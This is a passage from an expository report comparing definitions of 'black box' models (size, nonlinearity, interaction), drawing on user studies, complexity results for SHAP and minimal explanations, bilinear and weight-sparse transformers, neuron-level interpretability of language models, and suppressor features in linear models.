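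Random forests are large, nonlinear and full of interactions, so these results appear to count against all three views. But people who had a forest without SHAP saw nothing of how it worked, so they must have relied on the ranking of features and on what they already knew. For example, a teacher who expects a student with several past failures to fail again will agree with any reasonably accurate model about most students. The task measures whether people can anticipate ordinary predictions, which they can often do without seeing inside the model. Bell and colleagues similarly write that users can understand what a model does without understanding how it works.

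The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the second task. Participants saw one student's record but had to name the most important feature for the whole model, and some answered for that student instead. The displays also differed in both the amount of information and the type of model, so the studies are a poor test of nonlinearity. Like the apartment experiments, however, they show that extra detail about a model can confuse people.

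### Varying size and form separately

The evidence about model size is fairly consistent but covers a narrow range. People find two weights easier to use than eight, and short paths through a tree easier than long ones. The controlled comparison of linear models stops at eight features, which is much closer to the size of model A than of model B. The effect of nonlinearity depends on the kind of nonlinearity and on the question people are asked. When a list of weights doesn't show a curve in the model, people make large errors about amounts but small ones about direction. They make fewer errors with a small tree than with a logistic regression.

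None of these experiments compares a network with a linear model of equal length, which is the comparison that matters most for the dispute. That comparison requires a design that varies size and form independently. Four groups could each see a different model, with two straight-line effects, eight straight-line effects, two curved effects or eight curved effects. If every effect appeared as a graph, participants would make each prediction by reading one value per feature and adding the values, whether the lines were straight or curved. Researchers could also use a method from the apartment experiments and choose cases for which all four models give the same output.

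If the size view is right, people shown eight features would do worse than people shown two, whether the effects were straight lines or curves. If the nonlinearity view is right, people shown curves would do worse than people shown straight lines, especially when they had to apply what they knew about one case to another. The gap between curves and straight lines might also be wider with eight features than with two, which would mean that size and nonlinearity each make the other's effect worse. Søgaard's test cannot detect this. Further groups could see models with interactions between features, but those are harder to match because a heat map takes longer to read than a line.

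Some of the material for testing how well people follow linear, large and nonlinear models already exists. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) lists separate simulation questions for linear data with two to four features, predictions that depend on seven to nine features, a linear model with one added interaction, and curved functions such as exponential decay. A full test would also need models that are both large and nonlinear.

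Most participants in the existing experiments were lay people who spent a few minutes on a model they had no reason to care about, which limits what the experiments can establish. A credit analyst who uses the same model every day might learn to read eight weights easily. Expertise does not remove the difficulty entirely, though, since AI practitioners struggled with two-feature logistic models and experts did poorly with heat maps.

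Simulation is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Slack and colleagues treat success at their tasks as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be interpretable. For example, people could do the tasks with the repeated rule 4x(1 − x) without understanding its results. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach argue that researchers should instead test whether people can achieve their own goals with a model, such as finding a bug or deciding how much to trust it.

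People cannot practically simulate a model as large as B by hand, so researchers would have to ask them about its parts and its decisions instead. Zerilli's view predicts that people could say how much one kind of spending adds to the score, and the size view predicts that most could not explain why B refused a particular applicant.

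## How hard it is to compute explanations for linear and nonlinear models

Nobody can work through model B by hand in a reasonable time, but a computer can run it almost instantly and can also answer questions about its decisions. Complexity theory measures how the work of answering such questions grows as a model gets larger, so it can be used to compare models without relying on human readers. If size alone made models hard to explain, a linear model and a neural network of the same size would take similar amounts of work to explain.

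A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, and #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but no one has proved it. If they do differ, no NP-hard or #P-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time. The results below depend on this assumption, and they don't show how much slower the best algorithm must be.

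### Three questions about one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three kinds of model that make a yes-or-no decision from yes-or-no features. A linear classifier says yes if a weighted sum reaches a threshold. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches may rejoin. The neural networks have units like those of model E, in one or more layers. For each kind, the paper gives the cost of answering three questions:

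- What is the smallest number of features that must change to flip the decision?
- What is the smallest set of features that fixes the decision, so that it stays the same whatever values the others take?
- If certain features keep their values, how many ways of filling in the others keep the decision?

Dividing the answer to the third question by the number of ways to fill in the remaining features gives the probability that the decision stays the same when each of those features is equally likely to be yes or no.

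| Question | Linear classifier | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the decision | in P | in P | NP-complete |
| Smallest set that fixes it | in P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of completions that keep it | #P-complete | in P | #P-complete |

A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class. Theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.

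The first two questions are easier to answer for linear classifiers than for neural networks, and the third is in the same complexity class for both. Linear classifiers and decision diagrams are each easier on one question, so there is no general ranking of the two. Barceló and colleagues call one kind of model more interpretable than another if questions about it fall in a lower complexity class, but they do not claim that this is the right definition of interpretability.

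Explanations are hard to compute for networks because their units can act as logic gates. A unit that adds two flags, subtracts 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative outputs 1 only when both flags are set. A network of such units can represent any logical formula, so questions about networks include hard questions about logic. Even networks with a few layers have this difficulty. Under a further unproved assumption, the paper also shows that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided that their weights have few digits.

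### Why sorting works for a linear classifier

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 4 on this invented scale:

score = 4 × steady job + 3 × savings − 2 × missed payment − 1 × recent move

An applicant with a steady job, savings, no missed payment and a recent move scores 6. To find the smallest set of features that guarantees approval, a computer first calculates how much each feature adds to this applicant's score and the least it could add.

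| Feature | Applicant's value | Adds now | Adds at worst | Gain from fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | yes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Savings | yes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Missed payment | no | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Recent move | yes | −1 | −1 | 0 |

With no features fixed, the worst possible score is −3, so fixing features must raise it by at least 7 points to guarantee approval. Fixing the job raises the worst score to 1, and fixing the savings as well raises it to 4, which is enough. No single feature raises it by 7 points, and the next best pair raises it by only 6.

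Taking the largest gains first always finds a smallest set, because each feature's gain is the same no matter which others are already fixed. With four features, a computer could instead check all 16 subsets. With 3,000 features, there are far too many subsets to check, but a computer can still sort the gains in a fraction of a second. Sorting also finds the fewest changes that would flip the decision. Losing the job would lower the applicant's score from 6 to 2, so one change is enough.

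Sorting fails when features interact. In model D, fixing both flags determines the output, but fixing either one alone does not. The value of fixing one flag therefore depends on the other, and a computer has to consider combinations. Some interactions are still manageable. In a decision diagram, for example, a computer can find the fewest changes that reverse the decision by working back from the final answers and recording the minimum needed from each branching point.

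### Curves without interactions

Sorting also works for some nonlinear models. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that when each feature of an additive model has only a few possible values, finding the smallest change that alters the prediction and finding the smallest set of features that fixes it are both in P, whatever the shape of the curves.

In Model C, for example, suppose the lender records debt only as $0, $10,000, $20,000 or $30,000, so that the curve contributes −1, 0, −1 or −4 points. For an applicant who owes $10,000, fixing debt at that value gains 4 points, the difference between 0 and the worst value, −4. The computer can calculate this gain for each feature and sort the gains as before.

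If a feature can take very many values, finding the worst point on its curve can be difficult. It is still easy for smooth curves made of cubic pieces. When each curve is a neural network, as in a neural additive model, finding the smallest change that alters the prediction is NP-complete, and finding the smallest set of features that fixes the prediction is also hard. A model can therefore be hard to explain even if its features don't interact, as long as the function of a single feature is complicated enough.

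The difficulty of these two questions depends heavily on the model's form and very little on the number of features. But when features have few possible values, the important difference in form is between additive models and models with interactions. Curvature alone makes no difference, which supports the interaction view better than the nonlinearity view.

### Counting is hard for linear models too

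Unlike the first two, the third question is hard to answer even for a linear classifier. If the applicant above keeps only the steady job, the other features can be filled in eight ways, five of which lead to approval. Listing eight cases is easy, but each additional feature doubles the number. Counting the cases that lead to approval is #P-complete, because it includes the problem of counting how many selections of items stay within a weight limit.

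This problem is less hard for linear classifiers than for networks. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently approximate the count for any linear classifier, but not for networks, under standard assumptions. If a linear classifier's weights are small whole numbers, a computer can also find the exact count efficiently by keeping a table of how many combinations reach each total. With 3,000 yes-or-no features and whole-number weights between −1,000 and 1,000, the table would need about 9 billion entries, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. The problem remains hard for networks even when their weights are small whole numbers.

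### The cost of exact SHAP values

Computing SHAP values directly from their definition requires the model's expected output for every subset of features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, which have more than a million subsets. Some models allow a shortcut. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, a formula given in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). If applicants to model A owe $25,000 on average, someone who owes $10,000 gets −0.10 × (10 − 25) = 1.5 points for debt. The same calculation for every feature of model B takes 3,000 multiplications.

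Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when features are independent, computing exact SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. Subtracting a prediction's SHAP values from the prediction gives the average output. Conversely, a computer can recover the SHAP values by computing the average output under several different sets of feature probabilities and then solving linear equations.

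For linear regression, the average output equals the output for the average features. This isn't true of logistic regression, because its curve is S-shaped. Two applicants who score 0 and 4 have a 50% and a 98% chance of repaying, which averages 74%, but their average score of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the average probability is #P-hard, even when the features are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no. Computing exact SHAP values for the probability is therefore #P-hard too. This agrees with the strict version of the nonlinearity view, which counts even logistic regression as a black box, but the lender can avoid the problem by explaining the score instead of the probability.

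By this test, exact SHAP values are easy to compute for random forests that average the outputs of their trees, despite the forests' size and interactions. A computer can find each tree's average output from the probability of reaching each of its end points, and then average over the trees. Exact SHAP values are thus easier to compute for a forest that nobody can read than for the probability from a logistic regression, so how hard they are to compute is a poor guide to whether people can understand a model.

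A final nonlinear step can also make explanations hard to compute for other models. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, show that SHAP values are hard to compute for forests whose trees vote for a class, even when the features are independent. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz also find that, in additive models with few values per feature, computing SHAP values is easy for the sum but #P-complete for a yes-or-no decision based on it. In each case, the final step makes one feature's effect on the output depend on the other features.

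Dependence between features can make SHAP hard to compute for any model. In its original form, SHAP uses the known features to estimate the unknown ones, so a feature that the model ignores can receive credit for being correlated with one that it uses. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing this form of SHAP with dependent features is NP-hard even for a model that outputs one of its features. Marzouk and colleagues find that SHAP is no longer hard to compute for linear regression, under a broad class of dependent data, if it replaces unknown features with fixed reference values or draws them without regard to the known ones. For neural networks, SHAP remains hard to compute even with fixed reference values.

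According to *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025), SHAP values can be computed efficiently for binarized networks, whose weights and signals have only two possible values, if the networks' width and sparsity are both fixed. Fixing the number of layers is not enough. For large models, people usually approximate SHAP values instead. This is faster but, as Marzouk and colleagues note, comes without formal guarantees.

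### One decision or every decision

These questions each concern a single decision. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) also consider the smallest set of features that determines the decision for every possible applicant. This set consists of all the features that can ever change the decision.

| Model | Smallest set for one decision | Smallest set for all decisions |
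|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | in P | coNP-complete |
| Decision diagram | NP-complete | in P |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

(The class coNP is the mirror image of NP: a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "no" instead of a "yes".)

The global question is harder than the local one for linear classifiers and easier for the other two. Suppose a linear classifier has four yes-or-no features with weights of 40, 20, 10 and 1, and approves any total of at least 35. The first three features can produce totals of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 70. Adding 1 never moves a total across the threshold, so the fourth feature never affects a decision, although its weight is not zero. Nobody knows an efficient general method for checking whether some combination of 3,000 irregular weights comes close enough to the threshold for a given feature to matter. This limits Räz's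 point about local-to-global inference, because a weight shows how a feature affects the score everywhere but not whether the feature can ever change a decision.

Global questions are easier for trees and networks because there is only one minimal global set, whereas one decision can have exponentially many minimal sets. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) find in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the advantage of global questions is even larger when a set only has to preserve decisions with a chosen average probability, measured on a fixed dataset. For any model it can run, including a neural network, a computer can then efficiently find a set from which no feature can be dropped. The same task for one decision is NP-hard for neural networks and decision trees.

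The reason is that fixing one more feature never lowers the global average, but it can lower the probability for one applicant. In the four-feature loan example, keeping only the steady job preserves the approval in five of eight cases. Keeping both the steady job and the recent move preserves it in two of four, because the move counts against the applicant.

How hard an explanation is to compute can depend as much on the question it answers as on the model. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reports that some explanations require an impractical amount of computation even for decision trees and lists of rules. For explanations based on changing a decision, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) finds that the computation required varies greatly and is still unknown in many cases.

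### Quick to compute, too long to read

An explanation may be quick to compute but too long to be useful. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives the example of a linear classifier with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the threshold is 1,250. When every feature is "yes", the smallest set that guarantees the decision contains 251 features, the first and any 250 of the others. Sorting the features by weight finds such a set quickly, but few people would read an explanation that long.

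Subercaseaux and colleagues propose looking for a set of features that preserves the decision with high probability instead of certainty. In their example, the first feature alone does so with a probability of at least 0.999999 if the others are equally likely to be yes or no. Finding the smallest such set for an exact probability is hard even for linear classifiers, but they give an efficient algorithm that works if a slightly different probability is acceptable. They point out that a rejected borrower who asked for an explanation that holds for 95% of similar applicants would hardly mind if it held for 94.9997%.

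This works in their example because one feature dominates. Suppose a classifier has 3,000 yes-or-no features, each with a weight of 1, and approves anyone with at least 1,500 of them. For an approved applicant, the smallest set that guarantees the decision has 1,500 features. Even a set that keeps the decision the same with 95% probability needs almost 90 features, if the others are equally likely to be yes or no. The model is linear and a computer can find both sets easily, but no smaller sets would work.

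## Neural networks made less nonlinear or less dense

Some researchers have built neural networks that are less nonlinear or have fewer connections, then checked which parts they could interpret. Others have looked for interpretable parts inside ordinary networks.

### The linear regions of a small network

A unit that cuts off at zero, like those in model E, is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Inputs that switch on the same units form a region, and within each region a ReLU network is an ordinary weighted sum. The two-unit loan network with three features has four regions. Unit 1 is on if income exceeds $20,000 plus twice the debt. Unit 2 is on if the debt in thousands of dollars plus ten times the number of late payments exceeds 15.

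| Units switched on | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.2 + 0.05 × income − 0.2 × debt − 1 × late payments |
| Only unit 1 | −1.3 + 0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt |
| Only unit 2 | 1.2 − 0.1 × debt − 1 × late payments |
| Neither | −0.3 |

Each row is as easy to read as model A. For an applicant who earns $60,000 and has paid late once, another $1,000 of debt lowers the score by 0.2 if the debt is between $5,000 and $20,000, and by 0.1 outside that range. An analyst can apply the effects found for one applicant to everyone in the same region, but not to applicants outside it.

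With three features, a single layer of 100 ReLUs can divide applicants into at most 166,751 regions. With model E's 3,000 features, the limit rises to 2¹⁰⁰. A ReLU network is therefore opaque partly because of how many regions it has, which depends on its size as well as on the bend in each unit.

### Units that multiply instead of bending

Most language models are transformers. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process each word's position separately and resemble the layer in model E. In many recent transformers, each MLP unit computes two weighted sums, passes one of them through a curved function and multiplies the results. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, left out the curved function, so that each unit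 is simply a product:

unit = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) × (v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ)

This bilinear layer has as many weights as before and is still nonlinear, since doubling every input quadruples the output. But each unit expands into a weighted sum of products of two inputs, so a table with one number per pair of inputs describes it completely. Model D is a unit of this type, (flag 1 − flag 2) × (flag 1 − flag 2), which equals 1 if exactly one flag is set.

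For 3,000 inputs the table would have 9 million entries. Pearce and colleagues shorten it by rewriting any chosen output of the layer as a sum of squares:

output = λ₁ × (sum 1)² + λ₂ × (sum 2)² + …

Each sum is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its λ is the coefficient of its square. The weights in each sum form an eigenvector of the table, and λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The squares don't interact, so the layer is additive in these weighted sums, and a reader can study the strongest ones first.

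Pearce and colleagues tried this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive squares detect the top horizontal stroke in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. The negative squares were less intuitive. Keeping only a handful of squares lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. In a network trained without safeguards against overfitting, the squares showed that the network relied on stray pixels at the edge of the image. The researchers then used those pixels to build masks that made the network misclassify digits.

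Pearce and colleagues also had one case with a known answer, an earlier puzzle that had asked people to work out the hidden rule by which a network labelled images of digits. Solvers had needed the training data and a hint. When the researchers trained a bilinear network on the same task, a single strong square contained the rule, which was to output "yes" for images that resemble a particular "1" or its negative. However, their method doesn't work on the puzzle's original network.

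Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers reach the same loss (a measure of prediction error) as the layers they replace when trained for the same time, and a marginally higher loss when trained on the same amount of data.

They credit the "close-to-linear structure" of the layers, which seems to favour the nonlinearity definition. But they also say that the usual nonlinear functions introduce interactions among more than two inputs, which is the better explanation. Applying a nonlinear function to each input separately would leave a layer additive and readable, but the nonlinear functions in a transformer act on sums of many inputs. Bilinear layers are still nonlinear and no smaller, but they limit interactions to pairs of inputs. This limit applies only within a layer, because two bilinear layers in a row can multiply four inputs together.

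### What researchers mean by an internal feature

A middle layer of a deep network takes in values that earlier layers have computed, rather than variables such as income. Researchers who study these values also use the word "feature" for a meaningful pattern inside the network, which this report calls an internal feature. In the two-unit loan network, income is a feature, and the income left after subtracting $20,000 and twice the debt, which unit 1 measures, is an internal feature. People choose the features before training, but internal features form during training, so researchers have to find and name them.

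The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the values inside the first as a combination of a few internal features from a long list. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on a small bilinear transformer trained on simple stories. They found an internal feature that makes positive words such as "good" more likely after a negation such as "not". It becomes active only when the negation occurs together with internal features that make negative words more likely.

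The two strongest squares had a correlation of 0.66 with this internal feature, so they left more than half of its variation unexplained, even though the researchers had picked the feature as a good example. The method also depends on the autoencoder, and so on the text used to train it. Reading the weights directly therefore worked much better in shallow image networks than in language models.

### Transformers with most connections removed

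In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) kept the nonlinear functions but removed connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then chose 20 simple tasks in which the model picks one of two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that still does the task when the rest of the model is frozen at its average values. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

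One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron (a unit in an MLP layer) is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention step uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

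A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on longer lists because they dilute the average, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a neat diagram. However, the researchers chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

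Removing weights has much larger drawbacks than using bilinear layers. With the total number of parameters held fixed, removing more weights made the circuits smaller and the model less capable. Gao and colleagues call the models extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt that these models will ever match the most capable ones. The researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In a comment on leogao's 2025 announcement of the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for a model's high-level goals.

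Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to read. The total number of parameters rose, but each neuron had fewer connections. If size makes a network opaque, the relevant measure is the number of connections a reader has to follow rather than the total number of parameters.

The 2026 paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the small circuits don't match the model's "true computations". A circuit can give the right answers on a narrow task while the full model reaches them in another way.

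Even if the circuits are faithful, they can't show whether size or interactions make a network a black box. Removing a connection makes the network smaller and also reduces interactions, because inputs can't interact in a unit that doesn't receive them. The result is evidence against the claim that nonlinearity alone is enough, since researchers could follow the remaining units even though they are still nonlinear.

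### Single neurons in ordinary language models

Dense networks may also have more readable parts than researchers used to think. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in the image network Inception v1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for several concepts. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

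Evidence from 2026 has revived interest in neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that what MLP layers do can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire counted a neuron's positive and negative values separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of an open language model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one accepts as a single job.

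Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with later design improvements, without changing its size or training data. Earlier work had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer, but after retraining, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car. If this holds generally, neurons in large networks are no harder to interpret than those in small ones.

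A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests short descriptions of neurons in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. The paper acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

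*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The same neuron can still be active in unrelated contexts. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A reader who knows only when this neuron is active would think it had two functions, but it has the same effect on the output in both contexts.

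Some researchers doubt that these results change much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees that neurons probably don't share concepts in this way, but expects this sharing in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

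### How many neurons one word takes

A network can have too many neurons to understand even if each one is readable. Tigges and colleagues found that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that few neurons matter at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token (a word or piece of a word). The table gives the results for the four families of dense models.

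| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed rose because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. At ten seconds per neuron, reading descriptions of the 286,000 neurons behind one token would take more than a month without a break. The 92.2% figure is also favourable to Goodfire's case because it leaves out a block of neurons that is always on. With that block included, inneratom-ai estimates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the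 same rule.

These counts support Søgaard's claim that size is enough to make a network opaque, if understanding means taking in the whole prediction. Such a network resembles model B, whose 3,000 weights are each easy to read but too many to grasp together. This resemblance weakens Zerilli's contrast between the two, because people may be able to inspect a neural network part by part.

The resemblance to B is limited because B's contributions add up. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that the contents of a language model need not combine this way. Hewitt trained steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to the values inside a network to change its behaviour. Two of them each steer a model towards one task, but their sum steers it towards an unrelated task. Another vector steers towards four different tasks at four different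 strengths.

The first result is an interaction and the second is a nonlinear effect of one quantity. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave like this, so they show that it can happen inside a language model, but not how often it does. They also mean that a correct description of every neuron might not be enough to predict what a group of neurons does together. An analyst would also need to know how the neurons interact. If a network uses 286,000 neurons for one token, there are about 41 billion pairs to consider.

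## Which models need post-hoc explanation under each definition

Large neural networks are black boxes under the nonlinearity, size and interaction definitions. The smaller models that lenders and hospitals use can be black boxes under one definition but not another, and three more loan models illustrate the differences.

Model F is a decision tree of depth ten. It asks ten yes-or-no questions about each applicant, and each answer determines the next question, so the whole tree contains 1,023 questions. Model G is a random forest that averages the outputs of 500 such trees. Model H is a logistic regression that resembles model A but includes income twice, once as the applicant reports it and once as the bank records it:

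score = −1 + 0.10 × reported income − 0.05 × recorded income − 0.10 × debt − 0.8 × late payments

If the two income figures agree, H gives the same score as A.

### Eight models under four definitions

| Is it a black box? | Access | Nonlinearity | Size | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short weighted sum | if withheld | no | no | no |
| B, long weighted sum | if withheld | no | yes | no |
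| C, sum with one curve | if withheld | yes | no | no |
| D, exactly one of two flags | if withheld | yes | no | no |
| E, neural network | if withheld | yes | yes | yes |
| F, deep decision tree | if withheld | yes | yes as a whole, no for one decision | yes |
| G, random forest | if withheld | yes | yes | usually |
| H, logistic regression with correlated features | if withheld | no | no | no |

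The access column is the same in every row because secrecy doesn't depend on a model's form. Post-hoc explanation substitutes for disclosure when outsiders can run a secret model but can't see inside it.

Model B is a black box only under the size definition. An explanation of B therefore has to condense the model, for example by adding up its 3,000 contributions within categories such as travel and housing. Under the other definitions, B needs no post-hoc explanation because anyone can look up any weight.

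C and D are black boxes only under the nonlinearity definition, and post-hoc explanation adds little to either. If the features are independent, C's SHAP value for debt is the height of the debt curve for an applicant minus its average height, which a reader could see on a graph of the curve. For D, SHAP gives each flag 0.25, which is less informative to an applicant than the one-sentence rule. The nonlinearity definition therefore requires post-hoc explanations for some models that are easier to understand directly than through an attribution.

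Model F has interactions among up to ten features, but under the size definition it could be classed either way, like the large tree that Lipton describes. Whether G is a black box under the interaction definition depends on what the forest has learned. If its predictions are almost additive, like those of the stream-health forest, it is not a black box under that definition, but it still needs a procedure such as TreeHFD to show its curves.

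H is the only model besides A that is never a black box once the lender publishes it. It is also the easiest to misread, because its weight on recorded income makes it look as if the lender penalises people for earning more.

### Units and the meaning of a weighted sum

The size of a weight in model A depends on the feature's unit, so the weights alone don't show which feature matters more. Late payments have a weight of 0.8, and income has a weight of 0.05 for each $1,000. If the lender recorded income in units of $100,000, its weight would be 5 and every decision would stay the same. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, give the example of a model that uses an object's length and its weight in kilograms. When they measure length in metres instead of decimetres, length replaces weight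 as the feature that seems more important.

They also object to weighted sums more generally, calling linear models "quasi-explainable" when an explanation relies on terms foreign to the field in which people use the model. Doctors, for example, have no concept of blood pressure plus temperature. Even a weighted sum of systolic and diastolic blood pressure has no clear medical meaning.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues propose using a series of steps to approximate the line that separates two classes, and showing the user the rule for the step that covers the case. For model A, one rule might be that the lender approves anyone with no late payments who earns at least $60,000 and owes less than $20,000. A borrower would recognise every amount in this rule. But a full set of such rules would be much longer than A's formula, and steps can only approximate a sloping line.

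The objection works against ranking features by their weights, but it is weaker against the sum itself. A's weight on income is 0.05 points per $1,000, so multiplying it by income gives points, which the lender adds to the other points. The points also have a meaning, since each one multiplies the odds of repayment by about 2.7. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) reproduces a similar score from medicine, which predicts strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat.

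### Features that cancel noise

A feature can have a large weight even if it has no connection with the outcome. Suppose borrowers who repay usually have $3,000 in the bank and borrowers who default usually have $1,000. The lender sees one bank statement, which shows $1,000 more than usual just after payday and $1,000 less just before it. The lender also knows the date of the statement and can work out this payday effect. With both features in thousands of dollars, the following model is always right:

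score = −2 + recorded balance − payday effect

| Borrower | Statement taken | Recorded balance | Payday effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repays | after payday | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| repays | before payday | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| defaults | after payday | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| defaults | before payday | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If the four cases are equally common, the payday effect by itself gives no information about repayment. The recorded balance does, but it doesn't distinguish between the two borrowers with $2,000. Subtracting the payday effect removes the noise from the balance, so the two features get weights of equal size. Expressing each feature in standard deviations, a common remedy for differences in units, doesn't solve the problem, because the payday effect would still have about 70% as much weight as the balance.

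Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need age to judge whether a reading is high. They also give a formula for the case in which one feature contains the signal plus noise and the other contains only noise:

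weight of noise feature ÷ weight of useful feature = −c × s₁ ÷ s₂

Here c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the useful feature and the useless one. In the payday example, c is 1 and the standard deviations are equal, so the ratio is −1. With a correlation of 0.5 and ten times as much noise in the useful feature, the useless feature gets five times the weight of the useful one. If the noise is uncorrelated, the useless feature gets no weight.

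Researchers in brain imaging have used the weights of linear models as maps of brain activity, but a location with a large weight might only be helping to cancel noise from somewhere else. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) mentions a surgeon who must know where a mental function originates to decide where to remove tissue.

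Researchers now correct for this after training. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, multiplies a linear model's weights by the covariances between the features and then rescales the results. In the payday example, this procedure turns the weights of 1 and −1 into 1 and 0, because it measures how each feature varies with the score.

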